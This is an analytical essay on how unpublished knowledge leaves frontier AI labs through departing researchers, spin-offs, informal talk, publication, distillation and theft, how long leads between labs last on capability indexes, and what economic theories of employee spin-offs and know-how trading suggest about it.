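# Departing researchers, spin-off labs and the length of frontier AI leads

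## What a frontier lead is and how knowledge leaves a lab

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each keeps part of what it learns secret. A company that could keep all of its discoveries secret might build a growing lead, because only its own models would benefit from them. So far no company has stayed far ahead for long. A common explanation is that knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, whole teams leave to start competitors, and friends at rival companies talk. This is plausible, but other causes could also keep the companies close together, and an outside observer would see much the same thing.

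A frontier lab is a developer whose best general-purpose AI model is at or near the highest capability available. In November 2026 the clearest examples were Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many test scores into one number. A lead is how far one lab's best model is ahead of the next lab's, measured in months of progress. The leak is the flow of a lab's unpublished knowledge to rivals by any route, lawful or not, and the leak delay is the time between a discovery in one lab and its use by a rival.

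A hypothetical example shows why the delay before discoveries leak matters. Suppose two labs start level, one progresses 25% faster, and no knowledge passes between them. After twenty months, the slower lab has reached the point the faster one reached four months earlier. After five years it is a full year behind, and the gap keeps growing. If every discovery instead reaches the slower lab after four months, the gap never exceeds four months. In practice, leaks are patchier and a lab needs more than knowledge, but the part of a lead that rests on secrets cannot be longer than the leak delay.

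### What a rival may lack

A lab that is behind may lack written knowledge, such as code, papers and internal documents, or resources, such as chips, money and data. It may also lack tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge which experiment is worth running. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) treats tacit knowledge as a large part of expertise in fields from manufacturing to drug discovery, and says that a company trying to extract it from its experts depends on their ability to explain their own reasoning.

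A training run that keeps failing illustrates the difference. To train a language model, engineers feed it text for weeks and watch a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text and should fall over time. When the loss jumps, they usually go back to a saved copy of the model and resume from there. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released models, describes a case where this did not work. The software resumed the largest model's run from the same saved copy more than forty times, and training got past the spot only after restarting from a copy 500 steps older. A similar fault slightly earlier in the run had required going back about 3,500 steps. The developers deliberately left out a guard against such loops so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far to go back, and the report gives no formula for that decision.

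An engineer who has seen a failure before has a large advantage in diagnosing it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts and builds open models, trained a small model on 384 chips for nearly a month. When the team replaced the program that fed in the data, the loss became noisier. Someone recognised the pattern from a bug a few years earlier, when the team had shuffled its documents but not the passages inside each batch. They found a similar bug and reshuffled the data in about an hour. A team with the same code and logs, but no memory of the earlier bug, would have had little reason to look there.

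A careful team can also find faults through experiments instead of experience, if it has enough chips and time to run them. Later in the same project, the new model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor, and nobody recognised the cause. The team trained a test model with and without the one component it had never checked, found an error in how the software set the starting values, and had a fix within a day of noticing the problem. It then abandoned the run, after about a trillion words and word-pieces, and started again. Hugging Face has published the story, so any rival can now read about both bugs.

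Some unwritten knowledge is easy to put into words, so it isn't tacit. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that gives more capability from the same computing power, and some of the most valuable are very short. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also points out that a valuable method may be revealed in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A secret that short can get out without anyone changing jobs, but tacit knowledge, such as a sense of how far to rewind a broken training run, probably can't.

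A departing researcher cannot take a lab's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That spending covers experiments and service to customers as well as training compute, the total calculation used to train a model.

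### The routes out of a lab

Knowledge, or the abilities that result from it, can get from one lab to another in seven ways.

- Founding a rival: people leave an established developer and start a new one, a spin-off lab, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The press calls the research-first companies of the wave since 2024 neolabs, and Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe one of them, Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders included people who had led the later stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4o.
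- Joining a rival: a researcher takes a job at another existing lab and brings along whatever experience fits the new work. The traffic runs both ways, and Fletcher and Khan record that three of the Thinking Machines founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026.
- Informal talk: staff of rival labs meet at conferences and parties, and some of them discuss work. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, reports often hearing gossip about one AI company from friends at another.
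- Publication: labs publish papers, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. What they publish is usually tidier than what happened, since, as Hugging Face complains, reports show only what worked.
- Distillation: a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's, so that abilities pass without access to the original's code or parameters. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this, Epoch AI notes.
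- Independent rediscovery: a second lab works out the same method for itself, perhaps because a competitor's product showed that it could be done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the wait for this as part of a secret's "shelf life", which may be weeks or years.
- Theft: an insider copies files, or an outsider breaks in or pays someone for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a 2025 US indictment, which accuses an employee of a large technology firm of uploading its technical information and leaving to start a company.

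Founding a rival, joining a rival and informal talk depend on people moving or talking, while publication and distillation do not. Theft sometimes involves someone changing jobs, as the accused man in the indictment was, but a hacker needs no help from inside. Strictly, publication and rediscovery are not part of the leak, because a published method is no longer secret and a rediscovered one never left the first lab. They are on the list because they also shorten leads. Publication, rediscovery, distillation and hacking would all remain possible if a lab gave its work to automated research staff, meaning AI systems that do the work now done by its researchers and engineers.

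Different routes carry different kinds of knowledge. A paper describes the method but leaves out the failed attempts. A model's outputs pass on abilities but reveal little about how the developer produced them. Conversation works well for secrets that can be explained briefly. Tacit knowledge transfers best through a person who works at the new lab every day. A founding team may well bring more of it than the same people would if they joined different labs, since its members already know how their parts of the job fit together.

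It is hard to say how much knowledge leaves labs through talk. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs*, an older polemic, claims that a spy need only go to any party in San Francisco. Better evidence comes from a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025, where twenty experts ranked leaks through people, including careless conversation, above every other kind of threat. But they were judging what is feasible and did not count actual leaks. In at least one public example, the blog post *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* passes on an unnamed acquaintance's account of why training runs at Meta, Google and OpenAI went wrong. The post labels parts of this as rumour, so readers may have learned some expensive lessons for free or been misled.

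It is also very hard to tell afterwards whether a lab rediscovered an idea or heard it from someone. For example, Google's lab DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more training text. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the rule by then, but Buck does not explain how. They might have heard it from a friend or a new colleague, or run the same experiments. An outsider who sees only that all three labs knew the rule can't tell which.

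### Three claims in one

The idea that departures keep leads short is really three claims:

1. Researchers move a lot.
2. Their moves transfer useful knowledge.
3. The transfer is what keeps leads short.

Writers often move from claims about staff turnover to claims about the spread of knowledge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) moves in a single sentence from high turnover among AI researchers to rapid transfer of knowledge between organisations and countries. It adds that secrecy agreements and trade secret law do not stop general expertise from spreading. These claims may all be right, but each needs its own evidence.

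The claim that researchers move a lot is the easiest to check. Doing so requires job records that show what share of each lab's researchers leave each year, where they go, and whether the rate is unusual compared with software engineers in general. Stories about famous departures are a poor substitute. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same small group of people, which suggests that top people move often but gives no rate for the rest. Fletcher and Khan put the average stay of the Thinking Machines founders at OpenAI at three to four years, but they chose those people because they had left, so the figure doesn't cover the colleagues who stayed.

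To show that moves transfer useful knowledge, a study should look for a lab that starts doing something the new hire's old employer knew how to do, and does it sooner than similar labs that hired nobody from there. Even then, a better model after a good hire does not by itself prove that knowledge moved, because a gifted engineer can improve any team without bringing secrets from the last job. Economists have long studied this problem in other industries, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) points to direct evidence there of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have a lot of it.

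*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among 16,000 US firms. It estimates that the productivity gains that spread with these workers are two to three times those that spread with other information technology workers. This is a good reason to think AI know-how travels with people, but a weaker one in the case of frontier labs, which can make up only a tiny share of the firms studied. The study also measures firms' productivity, not the capability of their best models.

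The claim that transfer keeps leads short is the hardest to support, because it depends on what would have happened if people had stayed. One test is whether labs that hired from the leader caught up faster than labs with similar resources that only read papers and distilled. Another is whether leads last longer where non-compete clauses bar employees from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. A third would compare how long particular secrets took to leak with the length of leads at the time. Departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues left behind, as Axios notes, so each test has to allow for the possibility that they could shorten a lead by slowing the leader down, even if no knowledge reaches anyone else.

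Some informed people doubt this claim but accept much of the rest. Epoch AI argues that knowledge flows towards the leaders as well as away from them, and that a follower who understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. On that view, borrowed knowledge is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. This seems right about poorer labs, but it applies less to two frontier labs with similar budgets, because knowledge is one of the few things in which they can still differ.

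Buck doubts that AI companies have many important secrets, and guesses that a job inside one is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a poor measure of what a rival would gain, because the guess is about information useful for safety work and Buck already hears a good deal of gossip. But if the figure for commercial secrets were similar, stopping every leak would extend the leader's advantage by only a few months, even if researchers moved constantly and brought real knowledge with them.

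## Measurements of how long leads last

A few extra months of secrecy would matter much more if leads lasted for weeks than if they lasted for years. Most of the evidence on how long leads last comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped in November, lets people compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

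The method behind it, item response theory, began as a way of marking exams. As Fogelson, Brown and colleagues explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), it assumes that every model has one hidden level of ability, and that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as that ability rises. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

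### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

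Those seven weeks are a model's time at the top, but a company can stay there much longer by releasing a model that overtakes its own. The table lists some of the leaders since o1, with rounded scores from Epoch AI. The scores from September 2026 onwards come from two issues of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Released | Model | Company | ECI |
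|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 145 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161 |
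| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

On these scores, OpenAI held first place from April 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. That is a long lead for an industry in which the top model is said to change every seven weeks. Those short tenures mostly reflect how often the leading companies now release new models.

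But a company can be first for half a year without ever being far ahead, and OpenAI's margin during those fourteen months was sometimes tiny. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI scores at 155.9 and 155.6, respectively.

### From points to months

We can convert a gap in points into time using the rate at which the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth about 26 days. On that basis, OpenAI led Anthropic by roughly eight days on February 5.

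GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly an apparent lead can shrink. When OpenAI launched it in September 2026, SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reported an ECI score of 169 against a previous best of 163. Six points would be a lead of five months, but Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.1, which Mantell and Stewart put at 166, so Astra's actual lead was three points, or about two and a half months. By October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra.

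Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was five points above October's leaders, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic was not necessarily four months ahead, because OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The usual rate may also be out of date, since the record rose 13 points between June and November, more than twice what the trend predicts, although Epoch AI also revised its method during 2026. At that faster pace, five points would take only about two months.

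A lead of a given size lasts fewer months when everyone speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A follower would have needed about eight months to gain five points at the old rate and about four at the new one. Faster progress, rather than any change in how well companies keep secrets, may therefore explain part of why GPT-4 led for longer than the models since.

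Another approach is to count how long a rival takes to reach the leader's score, which requires no assumption about the trend. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, 2026, and Fable 5 matched it to within a third of a point 47 days later, on June 9. If training a large model takes around three months, that is too short for Anthropic to have learned something from the finished GPT-5.5 Pro and then trained a model with it. Anthropic must already have been close to reaching that score, whether through its own work or through knowledge that had leaked earlier.

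Gaps this small are also within the margin of error. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 with a range from 158.4 to 170.3, a span of about ten months of progress. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160, but Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3, so at least one change of leader depends on when the table is checked. The ranges probably overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, since some errors would move both scores together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models and has better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

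Other indexes don't always agree on which model is first. When Astra launched, SentiSense reported that Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models tied on that index, while Epoch AI's scores favoured Astra. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A lead of a few weeks on one index therefore isn't much evidence of anything.

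### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models are further back. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best of these models with the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in a similar analysis from October 2025.

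Four months may be too low. Edwards and Emberson also report an average gap of eight points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, fits this longer estimate, since it scored 152.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 seven months earlier. The two calculations can give different answers because the frontier moves in jumps and open-weight developers look best on the day they release a model. The difference between three months and four does not prove that the gap is growing. Epoch AI notes that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may actually be widening, but Epoch AI itself thinks the lag of open models has been roughly constant.

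The lag also varies by skill. On a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, at 160 in October 2026. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so the lag is six to seven months. By then the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, but an error of a few points would not close the 11-point gap.

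All these lags are short by the standards of most industries, for reasons that may or may not include staff changing jobs.

### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark cannot show a lead if it is saturated, meaning that all the leading models get nearly everything right. Mantell and Stewart give the example of an Epoch AI benchmark in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The leaders looked about level on those results, but at the hardest difficulty OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models tested won almost none.

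Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap between two developers' scores must close on any test with a maximum score. Even if one developer's effective computing power, which counts better chips and methods, grows faster than the other's forever, both developers' models approach 100%, so the difference between their scores shrinks to nothing. That difference may still matter a lot to users, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time, although their scores are less than one point apart. Small improvements near the top can also take much more compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through extra training compute alone takes roughly ninety times as much of it.

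The ECI has the advantage of having no maximum. Its scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so a developer with a steady tenfold advantage in computing would keep a steady lead in points. But the index infers those points from benchmarks that do have a maximum. On the S-shaped curve, a perfect score would imply infinite ability, so the software must treat 100% as a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of this number affects the results. It should matter most for the strongest models, whose leads we want to measure.

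Harder benchmarks help if they are sound. Epoch AI verified one of the eight benchmarks it had reviewed in October, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

### Models that companies hold back

Everything so far concerns models that outsiders can test. Companies finish models before they release them, and sometimes give the public a restricted version or nothing at all. The lead between two companies' best models is really

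true lead = lead between released models + the leader's delay before release − the rival's delay before release

If both companies hold their models back for three months, the public lead equals the real one. If the leader waits four months and the rival one, a public lead of two months is really five. Unequal delays can also make the company that is ahead look second.

A comparison of released models may have misidentified the leader in April 2026. The best released model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, five points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the index, which would be a lead of about four months. But Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview that month. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners were using it to find and fix software flaws before any public release. On the cybersecurity version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored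 162. So Anthropic had the better model in at least one important field, despite being months behind in released models. OpenAI may also have had a stronger unreleased model, so these scores don't establish which company was ahead.

Restricted access has continued since then:

- In May 2026, Google DeepMind had a system called AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI's table marks as unreleased. It has no ECI score.
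- In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public but kept its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for selected users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a way around its safeguards. Anthropic later restored access to both.
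- On September 30, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners, and it released the model publicly on October 13. Before that, Google's newest scored model was Gemini 3.8 Flash at 157. Google thus went from twelve points behind the leaders to three, though its researchers had obviously not made all that progress in October.
- In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

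Safeguards can distort the scores of public models too. When Anthropic launched version 5.2, it explained that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, those protections redirected about 8% of the index's tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score fairly describes what customers can buy, but it is a worse guide to what Anthropic knows how to build. The full model may be unusually strong on the redirected tasks.

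It is harder to find out how long companies keep finished models to themselves, but Anthropic's work on a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem offers a small clue. Fable 5.2 agents completed it in 30 hours, but an unreleased version of Claude had already done so in 11 days, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*. An outsider tracking only public models would have dated that ability too late. Two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, which suggests that the error can be as large as the leads themselves. During such a delay, rivals cannot distil the model, while the company's own researchers may be able to use it.

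## Economic theory of employees who leave with what they know

An AI company's researchers can resign whenever they like, even if the company keeps a finished model private for months. Economists were studying employees who leave with valuable knowledge decades before AI labs existed. Most of their theories are meant to explain why anyone founds a competitor when an established employer has more money and equipment and could, in principle, pay the person to stay.

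### Why secrets are hard to own

Secrets are hard to sell. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers can't judge what a secret is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who does pay can copy the information at little or no cost and resell it. The owner can use it privately instead, but Arrow thought that any productive use would reveal part of it, and he mentioned that information also spreads when staff move between firms. Legal rights help only partly, because it is very hard to define a piece of information in a way that distinguishes it from similar ones.

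Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. An inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is using the discovery, even if he never uses the original metal. Similarly, an AI lab that learns only that a rival's new training method worked has learned which experiments are worth paying for.

Arrow argued that society gets the most from a discovery when everyone can use it, because passing it on costs almost nothing. But firms that can't keep the profits from a discovery have less reason to look for one, so he expected them to spend too little on research.

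AI labs escape part of this problem because they can sell access to a model without explaining how they trained it, whereas a customer who buys a machine can take it apart. But labs still have to tell their own researchers how the models are trained.

### When an employer can pay people to stay

In 1983 the economists Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan asked how a firm should pay a scientist who could use the results of a project to set up a rival. They concluded that, with the right pay contract, the scientist leaves only if the firm and the rival will together earn more than the firm would have earned alone.

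For example, suppose a discovery earns the firm $100 million if the scientist stays. If she leaves, competition cuts the firm's profit to $55 million and her new company makes $30 million. The firm can offer her anything between $30 million and $45 million to stay, and both are better off than if she left. Now suppose her company would serve different customers, so the firm would still make $80 million after she left. The firm would pay at most $20 million to keep her, which is less than the $30 million she can make outside. She leaves, and their joint profit rises from $100 million to $110 million.

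*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) groups Pakes and Nitzan with theorists who assume that everyone in the firm knows about a discovery but that it is worth more to a start-up, perhaps because it would take sales from the firm's existing products. AI labs fit the assumption about shared knowledge quite well, since their researchers work in teams on the company's computers. But teamwork makes a secret much more expensive to protect. If five researchers could each take a $100 million discovery to a rival and earn $30 million there, keeping all five would cost at least $150 million.

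Anton and Yao (1995), in *Start-ups, Spin-offs, and Internal Projects*, consider an employee who has made a significant invention without her employer knowing. The law gives the invention little or no protection, and she would need little money to start a company. If she tells her employer, it might use the idea and pay her nothing. Anton and Yao find that she will sometimes leave even though the invention would have earned more in total at the original firm. In other cases, the firm has good reason to pay her a substantial sum to stay. Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee (2018), in *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship*, describe the fear that an employer will use an idea without paying for it as the traditional economic explanation for why employees start competing firms.

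A short algorithmic secret fits this model well because it's hard to protect legally and easy to carry. The model's assumption about money doesn't fit a frontier lab, which needs enormous amounts of computing power. A founder can raise the money, but that brings back Arrow's problem, because investors will want to know what they are paying for. Famous researchers may avoid this by raising money on their reputations.

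An employer should be able to outbid investors for an employee's invention. Bankman and Gilson note that the employer usually knows better what the invention is worth, and may also get some value from it that a venture capitalist cannot. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $50 million, and only the employer knows which. An investor who offers the average, $30 million, will be outbid if it is worth $50 million and will overpay by $20 million if it is worth $10 million. Investors who understand this should bid very cautiously, so it is puzzling that start-ups exist.

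Bankman and Gilson suggest that investors sometimes know more than the employer. They also see a drawback to bidding, since paying employees for their ideas gives them a reason to stake out private claims to their research. In an AI lab, where one person's experiment often depends on another's, researchers who hoard results to sell to management could do more damage than the occasional resignation.

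### Learning as part of the pay

So far the employee has brought the idea to the firm. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, an early version of *Spin-outs* (2006), study employees who learn from the firm instead. In each period of their model, a person can work outside the industry, work as a researcher at an existing firm, or run a firm. A researcher has a fixed chance of learning everything her employer knows, after which she can start a company with that knowledge. People know this when they accept a job, so they will work for less at a firm with more to teach:

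wage = outside wage − βλ[V(employer's know-how) − V(own know-how)]

Here λ is the chance of learning the employer's know-how during the period, V is the value of a person's future earnings given what she knows, and β is a discount for having to wait. If a researcher has a 20% chance of learning the firm's methods and would gain $2 million from knowing them, that chance is worth $400,000 to her, ignoring the discount. If she could earn $500,000 elsewhere, she'd accept $100,000 from the firm.

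In the model, only firms above a certain level of know-how produce spin-offs, because nobody can make a living by copying a backward firm. The departures don't harm the economy, because the firm has already been paid for its secrets through lower wages. Society in the model is better off the more easily employees can learn, and a planner would let every researcher learn everything.

The high pay of AI researchers at frontier labs doesn't refute the model, since the relevant comparison is with what the same person could earn elsewhere, and someone who already has valuable knowledge has less left to learn. A worse mismatch is that firms in the model gain no secrets from the people they hire, so knowledge spreads only when a researcher starts a company, not when one joins an existing rival. The model also leaves out every route that doesn't involve employees, such as distillation and independent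 rediscovery, so it can't be used to judge how much departures matter compared with those.

Franco and Filson compared their model with the history of the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. More advanced firms did produce more spin-offs. But spin-offs from the firms with the best technology tended to fail sooner. They conclude that technological know-how was harder to copy than knowledge of how to design and market new products early. Increasing the amount of data a disk could hold was often extremely expensive, and only large established firms managed it. Founders of an AI lab could be in a similar position if they know how to train a frontier model but can't afford the experiments needed to improve on it.

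Baslandze is more concerned about the effects on the original employer. Baslandze treats companies founded by departing inventors as a central source of economic growth, but finds that the departures may also weaken established firms' incentive to innovate. Which effect is larger in AI depends partly on whether labs can recover the cost of departures by paying staff less. A lab that has to outbid its rivals for staff may instead be paying extra for people who will later leave with its secrets.

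### Leaving over a disagreement

Klepper and Thompson doubted that any of these explanations covered the most famous spin-offs. They found that the founders of leading companies in the car, semiconductor and laser industries had often left their employers because of disagreements over technology and management. Such disagreements led to eight of the nine leading spin-offs in their table of early American car makers. At Olds Motor Works, for instance, the head of sales and the chief engineer wanted to build a four-cylinder car. The owners withdrew their support at the last minute, so in 1906 the two men left and built it with money from another car maker.

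Eight people founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 after a disagreement with their previous employer, and the company later produced 24 spin-offs of its own. Two groups left because Fairchild's head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of the integrated circuit, even though Fairchild had co-invented it.

Disagreements are hard to put into an economic model because, as Klepper and Thompson (2005) observe in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, rational people who talk to each other cannot disagree. If two colleagues start with the same beliefs and honestly share their evidence, each should adjust his opinion in response to the other's until they agree.

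Their later paper, published in a journal in 2010, gets around this by assuming that some managers are bad at judging proposals. Like-minded people found a firm, and its employees then receive different hints about the best strategy. Sharing these hints brings their views closer together, but the managers give too little weight to some good ideas. A spin-off forms if people outside the firm can judge an idea better and the idea is good enough to cover the cost of starting a company.

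Klepper and Thompson describe patterns in spin-offs across many industries. Better firms produce more spin-offs, and usually better ones. Departures increase around the time another company buys the firm, and in semiconductors they were also more common at firms that hired a chief executive from outside. In several industries the rate of spin-offs rises until a firm is about fourteen years old and then falls. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so its rate would still be rising, although a pattern from car makers and law firms may not hold for AI.

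A founder can also leave to continue with old ideas that the employer is abandoning. Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, note that history has many examples of such spin-offs. In their model, a team of managers uses one technology and considers switching to another of unknown value. A manager who disagrees strongly enough with the switch may leave to continue with the old technology.

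Of these models, this is probably the closest to the case of an AI researcher who leaves because she thinks her lab has given up on safety or on its original mission. It still isn't very close, because the managers in the model disagree about which technology is more valuable. Two AI researchers can agree about how much money a strategy will make and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Neither has to be irrational, and better judgment by their managers wouldn't settle the disagreement.

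Money may not persuade a researcher to stay either. The scientist in the earlier example would have stayed for between $30 million and $45 million. If she also thinks her employer is endangering the public, she may turn down $45 million and leave, even though leaving lowers joint profit. The main limit on her is that she needs investors, who will usually want a way to make a profit even if she cares about something else.

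A researcher's motive for leaving is also a poor guide to the knowledge she takes with her. Someone who quits over safety knows as much about training models as someone who quits to get rich. Founders who leave over a purely technical disagreement want to pursue an idea their employer rejected, but they also know the methods it uses.

### Swapping secrets with a rival's engineers

Employees can also pass on knowledge without leaving their firm. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) describes an engineer with a problem that nobody at his own firm can solve. He calls someone he has met at a conference, who may well work for a competitor. The contact refuses if the answer seems vital to his own firm. If it is useful but not vital, and the caller seems knowledgeable enough to return the favour, the contact helps, sometimes even running a special simulation on his firm's computer.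 Nobody keeps a record of these favours, but the caller feels a strong obligation to help in return.

von Hippel (1986), in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, analyses these exchanges as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down but both do better if neither does. Suppose that two firms each have one secret. A secret is worth $10 million to any firm that uses it, and a further $4 million to a firm that is the only one to have it. The results for each firm are:

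| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | $20 million | $10 million |
| Firm keeps quiet | $24 million | $14 million |

Suppose two rival firms each have a secret worth $10 million in ordinary use, plus another $4 million if no other firm has it. Whatever the rival does, a firm makes $4 million more by keeping quiet. But if both keep quiet they make $14 million each, and if both share they make $20 million each. Engineers who expect to need each other again have a good reason to share, because a firm that cheats gains $4 million once and then loses $6 million every time the two could have traded. If exclusivity were worth $12 million instead of $4 million, two silent firms would make $22 million each and neither should trade. Trading is therefore profitable when a secret's ordinary use is worth more than its exclusivity and the two sides will deal with each other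 again.

To see whether such trades happen, von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap instead of making steel from iron ore. He chose the four largest producers and six others picked at random, and later added Quanex because some managers had told him it behaved differently. All ten original firms traded technical secrets. Some trained competitors' workers for free or sent their own people to help set up equipment. They were selective about whom they helped, and managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral both told him the exchange "must be reciprocal". Some firms avoided trading with direct competitors, but they knew their information might reach those competitors through someone else.

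Most of these interviews were by telephone, and von Hippel could not check what the managers told him about their trading. He was reassured that people at different firms independently gave him detailed and very similar accounts.

Engineers sometimes give away too much. One minimill kept a minor method for rolling steel to itself for several years and made an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could produce a particular shape. It seems to have lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

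Customs also vary between industries. According to von Hippel's less systematic interviews in other industries, know-how trading was widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. Quanex, the exception among the steel firms, made specialty steels and said that secrecy was normal in that business. It also claimed to have nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of the other managers disputed this.

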